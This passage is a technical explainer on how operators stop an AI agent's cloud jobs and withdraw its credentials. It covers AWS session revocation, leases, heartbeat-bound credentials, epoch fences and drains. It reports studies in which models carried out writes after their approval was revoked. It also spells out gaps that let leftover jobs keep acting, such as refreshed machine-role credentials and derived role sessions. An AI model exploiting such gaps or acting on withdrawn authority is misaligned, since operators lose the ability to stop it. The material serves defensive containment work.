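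The cancel requests use the session's own access token. If an operator revokes that token first, every request will fail, and the program will clear the list anyway. The loop runs the same cleanup again moments later, but by then the list is empty. The jobs may keep running, with their identifiers left only in the log. Two small changes would fix this. The program could send the requests under a separate credential and remove a job from the list only after the platform confirms that it has ended.

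Shutting ml-intern down does less, because the shutdown routine has no step for cancelling cloud jobs. It saves the session's log and removes the sandbox, unless the agent is in local mode. A job still running at shutdown continues until it finishes or reaches its time limit. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives the default limit as 30 minutes, which would keep many forgotten jobs from running for long, but users can set a longer limit and often need to when training a model.

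ml-intern can also create scheduled jobs. A person must approve each one, even in the mode that otherwise approves the agent's actions automatically, and a comment in the code explains that scheduled jobs are too open-ended to skip this step. But neither the interruption routine nor the shutdown routine removes a schedule afterwards. If item D were an ml-intern schedule, it would still fire at 02:00 after either one.

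The agent's web interface handles interruptions differently. According to Hugging Face's *ML Intern API*, cancelling a turn does not stop jobs the agent has already launched, and users should manage those on the platform's jobs page or through a follow-up task. A follow-up task will not work after a revocation, because the agent no longer has the authority to carry it out. The difference in how interruptions are handled may come from a change between versions, but an operator who has tested one way of stopping the agent should not assume that the other has the same effect.

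A third-party program hosted on Hugging Face appears to derive from the same code. When someone deletes a session, its session manager cancels the agent's loop but sends no cancel request for cloud jobs. The program also puts interruptions in the same queue as the user's messages, which the loop reads only between turns. An interruption may therefore have to wait until the turn it is meant to stop has finished.

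### A procedure for stopping cloud work

After blocking the session's tool handles so that the agent can't launch anything new, the operator can work through the session's cloud jobs in the order below. Each call should use the operator's own credential.

1. **Disable triggers.** Delete the session's schedules and webhooks, turn off retry rules, set target counts to zero, and stop any workflow that would resubmit a job.
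2. **Stop runs.** Cancel queued runs before running ones, and parents before their children. Save each provider's reply in the ledger as "cancellation requested".
3. **Wait for a terminal state.** Check each job until it reaches a state from which it cannot resume. If it is still running when its grace period ends, use a stronger stop call or shut down its machine.
4. **List again by tag.** Run the reconciler's search for the session's tag immediately and again a few minutes later, and include schedules as well as jobs.

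Step 3 needs an exact list of terminal states for each provider. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists five job states: COMPLETED, CANCELED, ERROR, DELETED and RUNNING. A program that treats every state except RUNNING as final would work correctly with that list. A newer version adds SCHEDULING, for jobs that haven't started, and the same program would report those jobs as finished.

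The same status can also mean different things in different APIs. An OpenAI background response marked "incomplete" has ended, for instance because it reached its length limit. In the ML Intern API, which borrows much of its design from OpenAI's, an "incomplete" turn is paused, and someone can resume it by approving the agent's next action. The operator should therefore cancel paused turns as well as running ones.

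If step 4 turns up a job that started after 14:00:00, something has recreated it, and stopping it again won't help until the operator finds the trigger. Newer Hugging Face job records include an *initiator* field, which identifies the schedule that started a run. On other platforms, the operator may have to compare the job's start time with known schedules and recent webhook logs.

A run that starts after its schedule is deleted may only be delayed. GitHub warns that scheduled workflows can start late when its service is busy, so a run due at 13:55 may start at 14:03 even though the operator deleted the schedule at 14:00. The operator should still stop the run, but does not have to search for a hidden trigger unless another run starts.

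For item D, the operator should also check for a new run shortly after 02:00 in the schedule's time zone. The ledger row can stay open until then, since a schedule the operator missed, or a copy of it in another region, would start a run at that time.

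## Withdrawing credentials that running jobs hold

Even if the operator terminates item C, AWS will accept requests made with its credential until 14:30, and the job may have saved a copy in a file or passed one to another job. If the termination fails, the job can keep making changes for half an hour. The operator therefore has to stop the job and also withdraw its credential. How to withdraw the credential depends on where the job got it.

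### How a job comes to hold its own authority

Programs often receive a key in an *environment variable*, a named value that a process normally passes to each child it starts. If the agent's process holds a database key this way, the build script and the watcher from item B probably have copies. Deleting the variable in the agent's process does not delete those copies.

A cloud machine can also have a role attached. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, an application on the machine can then request temporary credentials for that role from a local address, and AWS automatically replaces the credentials before they expire. So a leftover process can keep collecting new credentials without going through the wrapper.

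A job can use one credential to obtain another. On AWS, a job with credentials for one role can *assume* a second role, if it has permission, and receive separate credentials for it. Zhu and Wang list such derived credentials among the things that can survive when an operator revokes a single token.

Finally, a job may hold a *signed link*, a web address whose signature lets anyone who has the link download or upload a particular file. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* explains that a link can be reused until it expires, and that one signed with a long-term key can last seven days. An upload link can overwrite an existing file.

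| Authority the job holds | What withdraws it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term key from an environment variable | Disabling the key at its issuer | Deleting the variable in the agent's process |
| Role attached to the machine | Detaching the role, then denying its existing sessions | Either step alone |
| Token the job obtained with another credential | Denying sessions of the role the token belongs to | Revoking only the credential the job started with |
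| Signed link | Revoking the credential that signed it | Blocking the tool that created it |

Disabling a key stops every copy of it from working, including copies that valid jobs use, along with every link signed with it. The ledger should therefore record which credential signed each link. A storage bucket's policy can also reject links older than a set limit, such as ten minutes, regardless of the expiry time the job set.

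### How AWS denies older sessions

A *role session* begins when a program assumes a role and receives temporary credentials. The credentials last one hour by default, and an administrator can raise the limit to 12 hours. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke them after AWS issues them. However, AWS checks the permissions behind the credentials at every request, so an operator can make them useless by denying those permissions.

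Suppose item C's credential belongs to a role called `agent-jobs`. At 14:00:00 the operator selects the role and chooses "Revoke active sessions". AWS then adds a policy to the role, with a rule like this:

```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Action": "*",
"Resource": "*",
"Condition": {
  "DateLessThan": {
    "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-10-07T14:00:30Z"
  }
}
```

The rule denies every request made with a credential that AWS issued to the role before 14:00:30. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the cut-off is about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that begin while the policy is still spreading through its systems. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that a policy change may not take effect for a few minutes. If the delay is three minutes and item C writes twice a second, the job can make 360 more writes.

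The denial also covers sessions that AWS's own services started under the role, so it can reach jobs as well as people. It still leaves several things working:

- **The job's process.** Its requests to AWS fail, but it keeps running and can still change a database or website that doesn't rely on AWS's permissions.
- **Later sessions.** Anyone who assumes the role after 14:00:30 receives working credentials. If item D's schedule uses this role, its 02:00 run will start normally.
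- **Long-term keys.** These have no issue time for the rule to test.
- **Other roles.** A session that the job started under a second role is subject to that role's policies. Some roles are reserved for AWS's own services, and an operator can't revoke their sessions at all.

The denial can also block valid sessions, because it applies to everyone using the role. If item F's two sessions share `agent-jobs`, the valid one loses access too. A company can avoid this by giving each agent session its own role, or by having the wrapper set a *source identity* when it obtains a credential.

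A source identity is a label, such as `session-81`, that nobody can change during the role session. It carries over when a job uses its credential to assume another role. A policy that denies requests labelled `session-81` can therefore block tokens the job obtained for itself, while other sessions continue. The operator has to attach the policy to every role the job may have assumed. The policy will not block a credential that the wrapper requested without the label, and the operator cannot add the label afterwards.

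The operator should explicitly deny the role access instead of just removing its permissions. A storage bucket can have its own policy that grants the job access, and that access may remain after the role's permissions are removed. An explicit denial on the role overrides the bucket's policy.

AWS has a more precise control for temporary access that a company delegates to an outside product provider. According to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*, an administrator can end one of these sessions immediately, which interrupts any work that depends on it. This doesn't work if someone approved the delegation request as the account's root user, so a company delegating access to an agent vendor should approve the request under an ordinary role.

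### When the machine supplies the credential

When a role is attached to a machine, denying its old sessions works only until AWS gives the machine new credentials. Suppose the build machine's current credentials expire at 18:00 and the operator revokes the role's sessions at 14:00:00. The watcher's requests to AWS begin to fail. By 17:55 AWS has supplied new credentials, which the denial does not cover because they were issued after 14:00:30. If the watcher is still running, it can then resume its work, nearly four hours after the revocation.

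Detaching the role without revoking its sessions fails differently, because the service supplying the credentials already has a set that it continues to hand out and AWS continues to accept (Mogull, 2023, *Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things*). The security company Uptycs found in its tests that a machine could use a detached role's credentials for up to six hours.

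The operator therefore has to detach the role first, so that the machine cannot obtain new credentials, and then revoke the role's sessions, so that the credentials it already holds stop working. If the operator revokes the sessions first, the machine might obtain new credentials before the role is detached.

Revoking a role's sessions also stops every legitimate program on the machine that uses the role, and getting those programs working again can take hours. When Mogull revoked a role's sessions, the machine kept supplying the revoked credentials until they expired, so a legitimate program kept failing. Switching the machine to a new role did not help immediately, because the program still had the old credentials in memory. If someone may have copied the credentials elsewhere, Mogull's least disruptive remedy is a policy that rejects requests from outside the company's cloud network. That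 policy would not stop the watcher, which runs inside the network.

Removing a key can also make a job run under different authority. A program that uses AWS's default search for credentials looks in environment variables first and tries the machine's role last. If an operator deletes a key from the build script's settings and the script restarts, it may run under the machine's role, which could have wider permissions than the key.

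### What a lease still allows

AWS checks permissions at every request, but some services check only a token's signature and expiry time. Such a service will accept a token until it expires, even after the issuer revokes it. A *lease*, which is authority that lapses at a set time unless the holder renews it, limits this delay. The operator only has to tell the issuer to refuse renewal.

The number of writes a job can still make is its write rate multiplied by the time left, including any error in the service's clock. Item C makes two writes a second. If nobody stops it at 14:00:00, it can still make the following numbers of writes.

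| Authority held at 14:00:00 | When the service begins to refuse | Further writes |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour credential issued at 13:30 | 14:30:00 | 1,800 s × 2 = 3,600 |
| 60-second lease last renewed at 13:59:50 | 14:00:50 | 50 s × 2 = 100 |
| The same lease, with the service's clock 5 seconds slow | 14:00:55 | 55 s × 2 = 110 |

A clock that is 5 seconds fast would instead prevent 10 writes, but it would also end valid leases early. The job could make 120 writes if it last renewed its lease just before the revocation, so the number to plan for is 120 plus any writes that clock error adds.

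These totals count only new requests. A service normally checks a credential only when a request arrives, so a write that it accepts at 14:00:49 can finish after the lease has ended. Similarly, a large download from an AWS signed link continues past the link's expiry time if it starts just before then, but the client cannot restart it if the connection drops.

Shorter leases give the issuer more renewals to handle. If 1,000 jobs each renew their lease halfway through its term, the issuer handles about one renewal every two seconds with one-hour leases and about 33 a second with 60-second leases.

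Short leases also make an issuer outage more serious. If jobs cannot reach the issuer, every 60-second lease expires within a minute, and valid jobs lose their authority along with the revoked ones. One-hour credentials renewed after 30 minutes would keep every valid job running for at least the first 30 minutes of an outage.

A design from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compromises by using tokens that last five minutes by default. Item C could make at most 600 writes on such a token, or slightly more with a slow clock. An agent can renew a token for the same or narrower permissions, but only a limited number of times, so even a forgotten job eventually loses its authority.

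The provider may not offer leases this short. The temporary credentials described in AWS's documentation last at least 15 minutes, which would allow item C up to 1,800 writes. To enforce a 60-second lease, a company could keep the AWS credential in a gateway that checks the job's lease and makes each write for the job.

### Credentials tied to a parent's heartbeat

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a form of lease that a service can check without contacting an issuer. Each parent agent sends its children a signed message, or heartbeat, every ten seconds. A child's credential works only with a recent heartbeat from its parent. When the operator shuts the parent down, the heartbeats stop and the children soon lose access.

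A call from a child goes through these steps:

1. The service sends the child a random number.
2. The child signs that number together with its latest heartbeat, and returns both with its credential.
3. The service uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is recent enough.
4. The service checks the parent's signature on the heartbeat, the child's signature on the reply, and that the credential belongs to a child of that parent.

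To check a heartbeat, the service needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it saved earlier. The child cannot produce a heartbeat because it does not have the parent's signing key. A thief who copies the child's key and latest heartbeat loses access when the child does.

The longest time a child can continue after its parent stops is the maximum heartbeat age, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus the clock error. With Deochake's recommended settings and accurate clocks, that is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, in which item C could make 80 writes. The longest delay measured with those settings was 39.2 seconds.

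Deochake also tested the scheme on five workers that used GPT-4o-mini to choose their tool calls. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds after their parent stopped. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so the scheme shortened the time they had without slowing them down. The one-hour tokens were still valid for almost an hour when the count ended. At the same rate, the workers could have made about 14,000 calls in total before the tokens expired.

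In another test, Deochake told a worker to ignore authentication errors and keep calling its tools. The worker kept calling them, but all ten calls failed. When Deochake stopped the agent at the top of a four-level delegation tree, the other 48 agents lost access within 16 seconds.

Heartbeats for 1,000 children use only about 16 kilobytes a second. In a simulation that dropped 10% of heartbeats, services refused only 0.15% of valid attempts. But if delivery fails completely for 40 seconds, every valid child loses access, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work.

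The parent can reduce this risk by sending heartbeats for future time slots in advance. Three spare heartbeats would let valid children continue through another 30 seconds of failed delivery, but would give children of a revoked parent the same extra time. The time until refusal also rose, from 40 seconds to 70, when a service's clock was 30 seconds slow.

This works only if every service adds the heartbeat check. Deochake suggests giving the tokens a long ordinary lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat check will normally end access much sooner. A service that checks only the ordinary expiry time would accept a revoked job's token for up to a day. At two writes a second, that allows up to 172,800 writes, compared with 3,600 in the time left on item C's one-hour credential.

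The operator also has to be sure the heartbeats have stopped, because cutting the parent's tool handles does not end the program that sends them. Anyone who has copied the parent's signing key can produce new heartbeats, and services will accept these until they receive an instruction to reject that key. Deochake therefore assumes that secure hardware protects the key. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), which designs controls for agents that replace and copy themselves, treats Deochake's scheme as a usable component only where its timing assumptions fit the rest of the system. Deochake ran the experiments on one workstation, partly with simulated network faults, and did not test the scheme across several real regions.

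### Credentials that run out after a set number of operations

Under a time limit, a faster job can do more before its credential expires. If item C sped up to 200 writes a second, it could make 10,000 writes in the 50 seconds left on its lease instead of 100. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting the number of operations instead. A credential might permit 100 operations, after which the job has to request another, and the issuer refuses if the job's authority has been revoked. After revocation, the job could then make at most 100 more writes with that credential, at any speed.

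Parakhin takes the idea from computer processors, where each core keeps its own copies of shared data and must not keep using a copy after another core has changed the original. A token is likewise a copy of a permission that may have changed since the issuer made the copy. Some graphics processors refresh their copies at fixed points in a program, and Parakhin's operation limit creates such points for refreshing permissions.

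In one simulation, five agents acted at random until they began making bursts of 12 operations per time step. The program detected the change and revoked their authority. Over ten runs, agents with a 100-operation limit made an average of 16.0 unauthorized operations, compared with 2,950.8 for agents with a time-based lease.

The lease in that comparison lasted 3,000 ticks and each run lasted 300, so the lease never expired. The figure of 2,950.8 comes from 12 operations a tick over the roughly 246 ticks between the revocation and the end of the run. A longer run would have raised it. A 60-tick lease would have capped it at about 720, or 45 times the result for the operation limit, compared with the 184 times that Parakhin reports.

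Parakhin's other two scenarios show how much the operation limit's advantage depends on the agent's speed. An agent making 100 operations a tick made 6,000 unauthorized ones under a 60-tick lease and 50 under a 50-operation limit, exactly as the formulas predict. In a slower banking scenario, the average was 29.9 under the lease and 32.3 under the operation limit. These results all come from a simulation without real services, so they test the arithmetic but not whether a provider could enforce the limit.

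At its normal speed, item C would use up a 100-operation credential in 50 seconds and renew it 72 times an hour, about as often as a job on a one-minute lease. A job that wrote only once an hour would take more than four days to use up the same credential and would remain a carrier all that time. A credential should therefore expire after a set time or a set number of operations, whichever comes first.

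Something other than the job also has to count its operations, because a compromised job could ignore its own limit. If several services accept the same credential, they need a shared count, or the job could make 100 writes at each. Parakhin's limit applies to each permission separately, so a job with ten permissions could make 1,000 unauthorized operations in total. The limit also doesn't restrict how much harm each operation does, and a single one could delete an entire table.

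## Refusing late effects at the receiving service

Short leases and operation limits do not stop a request that a service has already accepted, such as item E, the email waiting in the mail service's queue until 14:00:30. The mail service can still refuse to send it if it rechecks the session's authority first. This kind of check, in which the receiving service refuses requests made under a revoked epoch or grant, is called a *fence*.

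### The gap between a check and its effect

Many services check authority in one step and apply the change in another:

```
if the session's epoch is 7:
    apply the change
```

If the operator revokes the session after the first line has run, the change still goes ahead. The gap between the two lines may last a microsecond, or several hours if the change waits in a queue. A gate in front of the service, such as the one in *Stop Means Stop*, shortens the gap but can't eliminate it.

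Checking again shortly before the write doesn't close the gap either. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro tested this with an agent that changed a support ticket. One service held the approval and another held the ticket. After the agent prepared its request, Santos-Grueiro revoked the approval but left the ticket unchanged.

| Defence | Approval revoked before the last check | Approval revoked after the last check |
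|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Ticket service checks that the ticket's version is the same | Change applied | Change applied |
| Client reads both services again before the write | Change refused | Change applied |
| Single-use reservation, explained below | Change refused | Change refused |

Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs. As in the earlier deployment example, the version check did not detect the revocation because only the permission had changed.

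### Checking in the same step as the write

To close the gap, the service has to check authority and apply the change in one *atomic* step, which no other operation can interrupt. In a database, that step is a transaction:

```
begin transaction
    lock the session's row and read its epoch
    if the epoch is not 7: roll back and refuse
    apply the change
commit
```

The operator revokes the session by updating the same row, so the lock puts the two operations in order. If the revocation comes first, the transaction reads epoch 8 and refuses the change. If the transaction gets the lock first, the revocation waits until the change has committed. Santos-Grueiro calls this approach *commit-time authorization*.

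For a slow operation such as item A, the 60-second database update, the timing of the lock determines whether the revocation can stop it. If the update takes the lock when it starts at 13:59:40, the revocation at 14:00:00 has to wait 40 seconds, and the rows change anyway. If the update takes the lock just before committing, the revocation goes through immediately. The update then reads epoch 8 at 14:00:40, and the database rolls it back. The final check has to read the current epoch, because a transaction working from a snapshot taken at 13:59:40 would still read epoch 7.

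An epoch is only one of the facts that a service may need to check. Commit-time authorization also requires that the request match the approved change exactly, that the facts behind the approval still hold, that any earlier steps have finished, and that nobody has cancelled this branch of the work. All of this has to come from a single approval. Santos-Grueiro gives an example of what can otherwise go wrong:

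1. An owner gives approval 3 for a change to version 7 of a ticket.
2. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version.
3. The owner revokes approval 4 but never withdraws approval 3.

A service that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that names version 8 will find approval 3 in the first check and approval 4 in the second. Both checks pass, even though no live approval covers a change to version 8. The service can prevent this by requiring every piece of evidence to name the approval it belongs to.

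An atomic check still verifies only the facts it includes. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a system that rechecks the current state at commit. On an outside test suite, the system allowed all 700 legitimate cases but permitted invalid effects on 25% of the attack suite, because those attacks broke rules it did not represent.

### An epoch check on the queued email

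For item E, the mail service has to store the session's epoch with each message and keep its own record of the current epoch. Suppose the agent queued the email at 13:55.

| Time | Event | Epoch on the email | Current epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:55:00 | The mail service accepts the email | 7 | 7 |
| 14:00:00 | The operator revokes the session | 7 | 8 |
| 14:00:30 | A worker takes the email from the queue, compares the epochs and refuses to send | 7 | 8 |

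The revocation leaves the email in the queue, and the operator doesn't need to know the email exists. The worker follows the rule in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) and denies any request whose epoch differs from the current one. The worker should keep the refused email so the operator can see what the agent was trying to send.

Sending an email can't be part of a database transaction, because the recipient's server belongs to someone else. The worker can instead check the epoch and mark the message as "sending" in one transaction, then connect to the recipient's server. If the operator revokes the session while the message is marked "sending", the mail service has to wait for the delivery to succeed or fail before it reports that the revocation is complete. *PACE* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, similarly checks the epoch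 and takes a lease in one atomic step. The call never goes out if the epoch has already changed. Otherwise, the epoch can't change until the lease ends.

The mail service must also receive the new epoch in time. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured this delay for a broker that polled a revocation service every five seconds. The broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and up to 5.2 seconds, to start refusing every request. With a 5.2-second delay, a revocation at 14:00:00 would stop item E with about 25 seconds to spare, but one at 14:00:27 might come too late.

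If the connection to the revocation service fails, the mail service's copy of the epoch may be hours old. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) therefore requires a service to refuse requests once its revocation data exceeds a fixed age. It also forbids reusing an old epoch. If the operator restores the session the next morning, the session should get epoch 9, because returning to epoch 7 would make the refused email valid again.

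An epoch on its own doesn't limit what a request can do. In all three of Santos-Grueiro's test services, approvals that named only an epoch could authorize a different change from the one the owner had approved. For item E, an approval to email one customer could be used to email another. Adding the exact change to each approval took 30 lines of code and stopped all six such cases. Valid changes can also be refused if an epoch covers too much. When each service used one counter for everything, it refused nine valid changes after unrelated events had advanced the counter. Using a separate epoch for each session avoids that problem.

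### Single-use reservations across two services

A transaction can lock a row in its own database but not in another company's approval service, so the approval could become invalid while the transaction is running. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is a *single-use reservation*, a signed permission for one exact change that expires soon after it is issued.

Suppose one service holds the approval to change a customer's address and another holds the customer's record, which is at version 7. The change then takes three steps:

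1. The agent's wrapper asks the approval service for a reservation.
2. The approval service checks that the approval is still valid. It then signs a reservation that names the approval, the new address, version 7 of the record, an expiry time and a random identifier.
3. In one transaction, the record service checks the signature, the expiry time, the address and the version, and confirms that it has never seen the identifier before. It then changes the address and saves the identifier as used.

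If the owner revokes the approval before step 2, the approval service issues no reservation. If the owner revokes it between steps 2 and 3, the reservation still works until it expires. In one test, Santos-Grueiro issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set it to expire at tick 12, and revoked the approval at tick 11. The record service would still accept the reservation at tick 12 but refused it at tick 13.

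The longest time between issue and use is τ + 2ε, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest error in either service's clock. With a one-second lifetime and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, the limit is 1.01 seconds, so after a revocation at 14:00:00, no reservation could be used later than 14:00:01.01. A reservation is therefore a lease for a single write, but an agent that holds 20 can still make 20 writes. Preventing writes during this last second requires either a reservation that the approval service can withdraw or a commit that both services coordinate.

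A reservation lifetime that is too short blocks valid work. With 16 client processes changing different records across two cloud machines, 96.75% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime, and 100% finished within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 workers ran in one program on a desktop computer, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, because the median time between a reservation's issue and its use was 342 milliseconds. When 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded at any lifetime, because the first change moved the record to a new version.

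Santos-Grueiro also measured the delay added by CommitGate, the program that chooses which approval to use. Compared with simpler code that enforced the same policy, CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and, on average, less than a millisecond to the whole process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Both versions checked authority, so these figures don't measure the delay from adding checks to a service that has none. That delay is probably longer, since a reservation takes three web requests and an unprotected write takes only one.

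Making each reservation single-use doesn't limit how many an agent can get from one approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) tested 4,036 requests that repeated an action the user had already approved. Systems that tracked only the identifier on each token rejected the used token but issued a fresh one for every repeat. The approval service therefore has to keep a lasting record of the user's decision and count every reservation against it.

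Agents that share a limit need the same kind of record. Zhou and Zhang describe a case in which a main agent hands two other agents a task that permits one purchase. If each may buy one item, together they can buy two without either exceeding its own limit. To prevent this, a shared record has to check the remaining quantity and reserve the item in one atomic step.

### How agents respond when an approval disappears

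Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would notice a revocation and stop by themselves. Each of the 18 tasks ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a ticket, which the instructions allowed only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each task, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a status tool that it could use at any time.

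The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority. The services in these runs did not recheck authority before the write.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
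| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has lower totals because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs. The filter refused some tasks far more often than others, so the remaining runs are not a random sample.

Without a signal, the agents often had no way to discover the change. But in 14 of the 36 runs, they could have discovered it with their ordinary reading tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of those runs without authority, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 9.

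The notice worked well for the three strongest models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse, partly because in 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions it sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when a model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in nearly every run, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in a third of its runs, and its unauthorized completions fell only from 30 to 22.

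Even a careful model can't react to a revocation that comes after its last turn. Santos-Grueiro showed this with LangChain, a framework for building agents that can pause a write until a person approves it. LangChain then carries out the write without rereading the approval or the ticket. In 23 runs, the owner changed something during that pause, and all 28 waiting writes went ahead without authority. In matching runs, an added check refused all 28.

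A longer test used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to fix two bugs and publish the result. The owner revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made four attempts. When the publishing service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, it applied all 12 revoked writes. When it also checked the approval in the same step as the write, it applied none. It still allowed all 12 writes in runs where the owner had not revoked permission.

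The code passed its tests in all of these runs, so a monitor that checked only task success would have missed the problem. None of the three models used the status command before first trying to publish. After the service refused, the agents continued in 11 of 12 runs by publishing to a separately approved staging site, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other. The two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence of how they would respond to a refusal.

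### Late effects in Kubernetes and NATS

Widely used infrastructure can also apply an effect after reporting that a permission or message is gone. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro paused authorized work, withdrew its authority, waited for the system to report success, and then let the work continue.

| System | Late effects after the system's own success signal | Late effects after the repaired success signal | Repair |
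|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Check the permission again |
| NATS | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Wait for accepted work to finish |
| Kafka | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Close the old epoch and wait for accepted work to finish |

The tests forced the timing, so these results show that the late effects are possible but not how often they occur.

In the Kubernetes test, Santos-Grueiro paused a request to create a configuration object just after Kubernetes had approved it, then deleted the only rule that gave the user permission. Kubernetes refused a new request but stored the object from the paused one. The repair added a second permission check after the pause. The check and the storage are not one atomic operation, so a revocation can still occur between them, though the gap is much smaller.

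NATS passes messages between programs, and an operator can purge (delete) the messages it has stored. After one purge, its counters showed no messages stored or waiting, but an application that had already received a message went on to publish a new record based on it. NATS's maintainers consider it intentional that a purge doesn't stop work on delivered messages, so an operator shouldn't expect a future version to change this.

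The repair for NATS reports the purge as complete to the operator only after the application finishes. The application still publishes its record, but it does so before that report. The zero in the table therefore means something different for NATS than for Kubernetes, where the repair prevented the object from being stored.

### Closing the gap in Kafka

Each Kafka server keeps its own copy of the permission rules, so a server can accept a write under a rule that the operator has just deleted. This happened in all 10 trials that relied on Kafka's own success signal.

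Even after every server has applied the deletion, a write that a server authorized earlier can still go through, as the paused Kafka write in the first section did. Santos-Grueiro built a prototype called Effect Fence to deal with both problems. It combines a fence with a drain:

1. When a server authorizes a write, the prototype records the current epoch, say epoch 4.
2. Just before the server stores the message, the write has to pass a gate. If epoch 4 is still current, the gate gives the write a lease that lasts until the server has stored the message.
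3. When the operator deletes the permission, the gate closes epoch 4 and issues no more leases for it.
4. The prototype waits for the existing epoch 4 leases to end.
5. It also waits for evidence that every server has applied the deletion since its last restart, and only then reports success.

The gate rejects any write that reaches it after step 3. A write that already has a lease goes through, but the operator doesn't receive the success signal until that write has finished. In 120 trials with a stalled write, the prototype never reported success while the write still held its lease.

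Closing the epoch and waiting for existing leases are both necessary. When Santos-Grueiro closed the epoch without waiting, an old write could still get through in all eight runs. The result was the same when he waited for the old writes but continued to admit new ones.

The prototype slowed Kafka down. The table compares it with unmodified Kafka when 32 and 128 clients write at once. "Slow writes" refers to the 99th-percentile write time, which only the slowest 1% of writes exceed.

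| Version | Throughput, 32 clients | Throughput, 128 clients | Slow writes, 32 clients | Slow writes, 128 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and drain only | −4.2% | −11.8% | +10.4 ms | +36.5 ms |
| Full version, with evidence from every server | −18.9% | −15.0% | +89.1 ms | +2.3 ms |

These figures are medians of 12 paired runs, which varied widely. With 128 clients, the full version's throughput ranged from 42.4% lower to 23.4% higher than unmodified Kafka's. The medians give a rough idea of the overhead but aren't precise enough to show which part of the prototype causes it.

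Revocation was usually fast. When its evidence from the servers was up to date, the prototype reported success a median of 18.6 milliseconds after Kafka had deleted the rule. After a restart of the permission checker, this took about 5.3 seconds.

The drain doesn't have to delay other users. Santos-Grueiro stalled one write for at least 1.5 seconds while an unrelated client continued to send messages. The unrelated messages finished during the stall in all four runs with a gate that covered only the revoked permission, but waited in all four runs with a gate that covered everything on the server.

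The prototype covers one user writing to one topic on a fixed set of servers. It doesn't cover Kafka's transactions or a user who has permission through another credential. A company would also have to maintain the prototype's connection to Kafka's internal code as Kafka changes.

### Choosing between rechecking and draining

A recheck prevents the effect, while a drain lets it happen and delays the report that the revocation is complete. A recheck is therefore better when the operator suspects that an attacker has been steering the agent. If the mail service only drained its queue, it would send item E at 14:00:30 and then report that the revocation was complete.

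Rechecking works only if the service can still refuse after the revocation. That is no longer possible once the worker has sent the email to the recipient's server, or once NATS has handed a message to an application that never checks authority. The operator can then only wait for the work to finish or try to stop it directly.

Draining a job, which means letting it finish, can also be safer than stopping it partway. If the database rechecked authority between the two steps of the job that moves 200,000 customer records, it would stop the job halfway and leave customers unable to log in. The database should therefore let that job finish after a routine revocation.

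Draining has no time limit of its own, because a stalled write can hold its lease indefinitely. The operator should set a deadline and, if it passes, report the revocation as unfinished. Ending the lease by force would signal success without stopping the write, which could still take effect afterwards.

Most services will need both a recheck as late as possible and a drain for anything that has already passed it. The fence should be in place before the operator cancels jobs, so that it also catches retries that the cancellations trigger.

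### What a proxy can enforce

A company can't add an epoch check to a service it doesn't run, and a typical email or payment provider has no field for the epoch of a customer's agent. The company can instead send its agents' requests through a *proxy*, a program that checks each request before forwarding it to the provider. The wrapper that issues tool handles is already a simple proxy.

A proxy can refuse every new request made under an old epoch. It can also inspect a request's details. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program run. The command is routine unless it sets the number to zero, which shuts the program down.

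The company can also have the proxy delay handing emails to the mail provider. Once the agent gives item E to the provider at 13:55, the proxy can no longer stop it. But if the proxy keeps the email in its own queue until 14:00:30, it can check the epoch just before forwarding it. A revocation at 14:00:00 then stops the email, even though the provider doesn't check epochs. The same approach works for any delayed action that the company can schedule itself.

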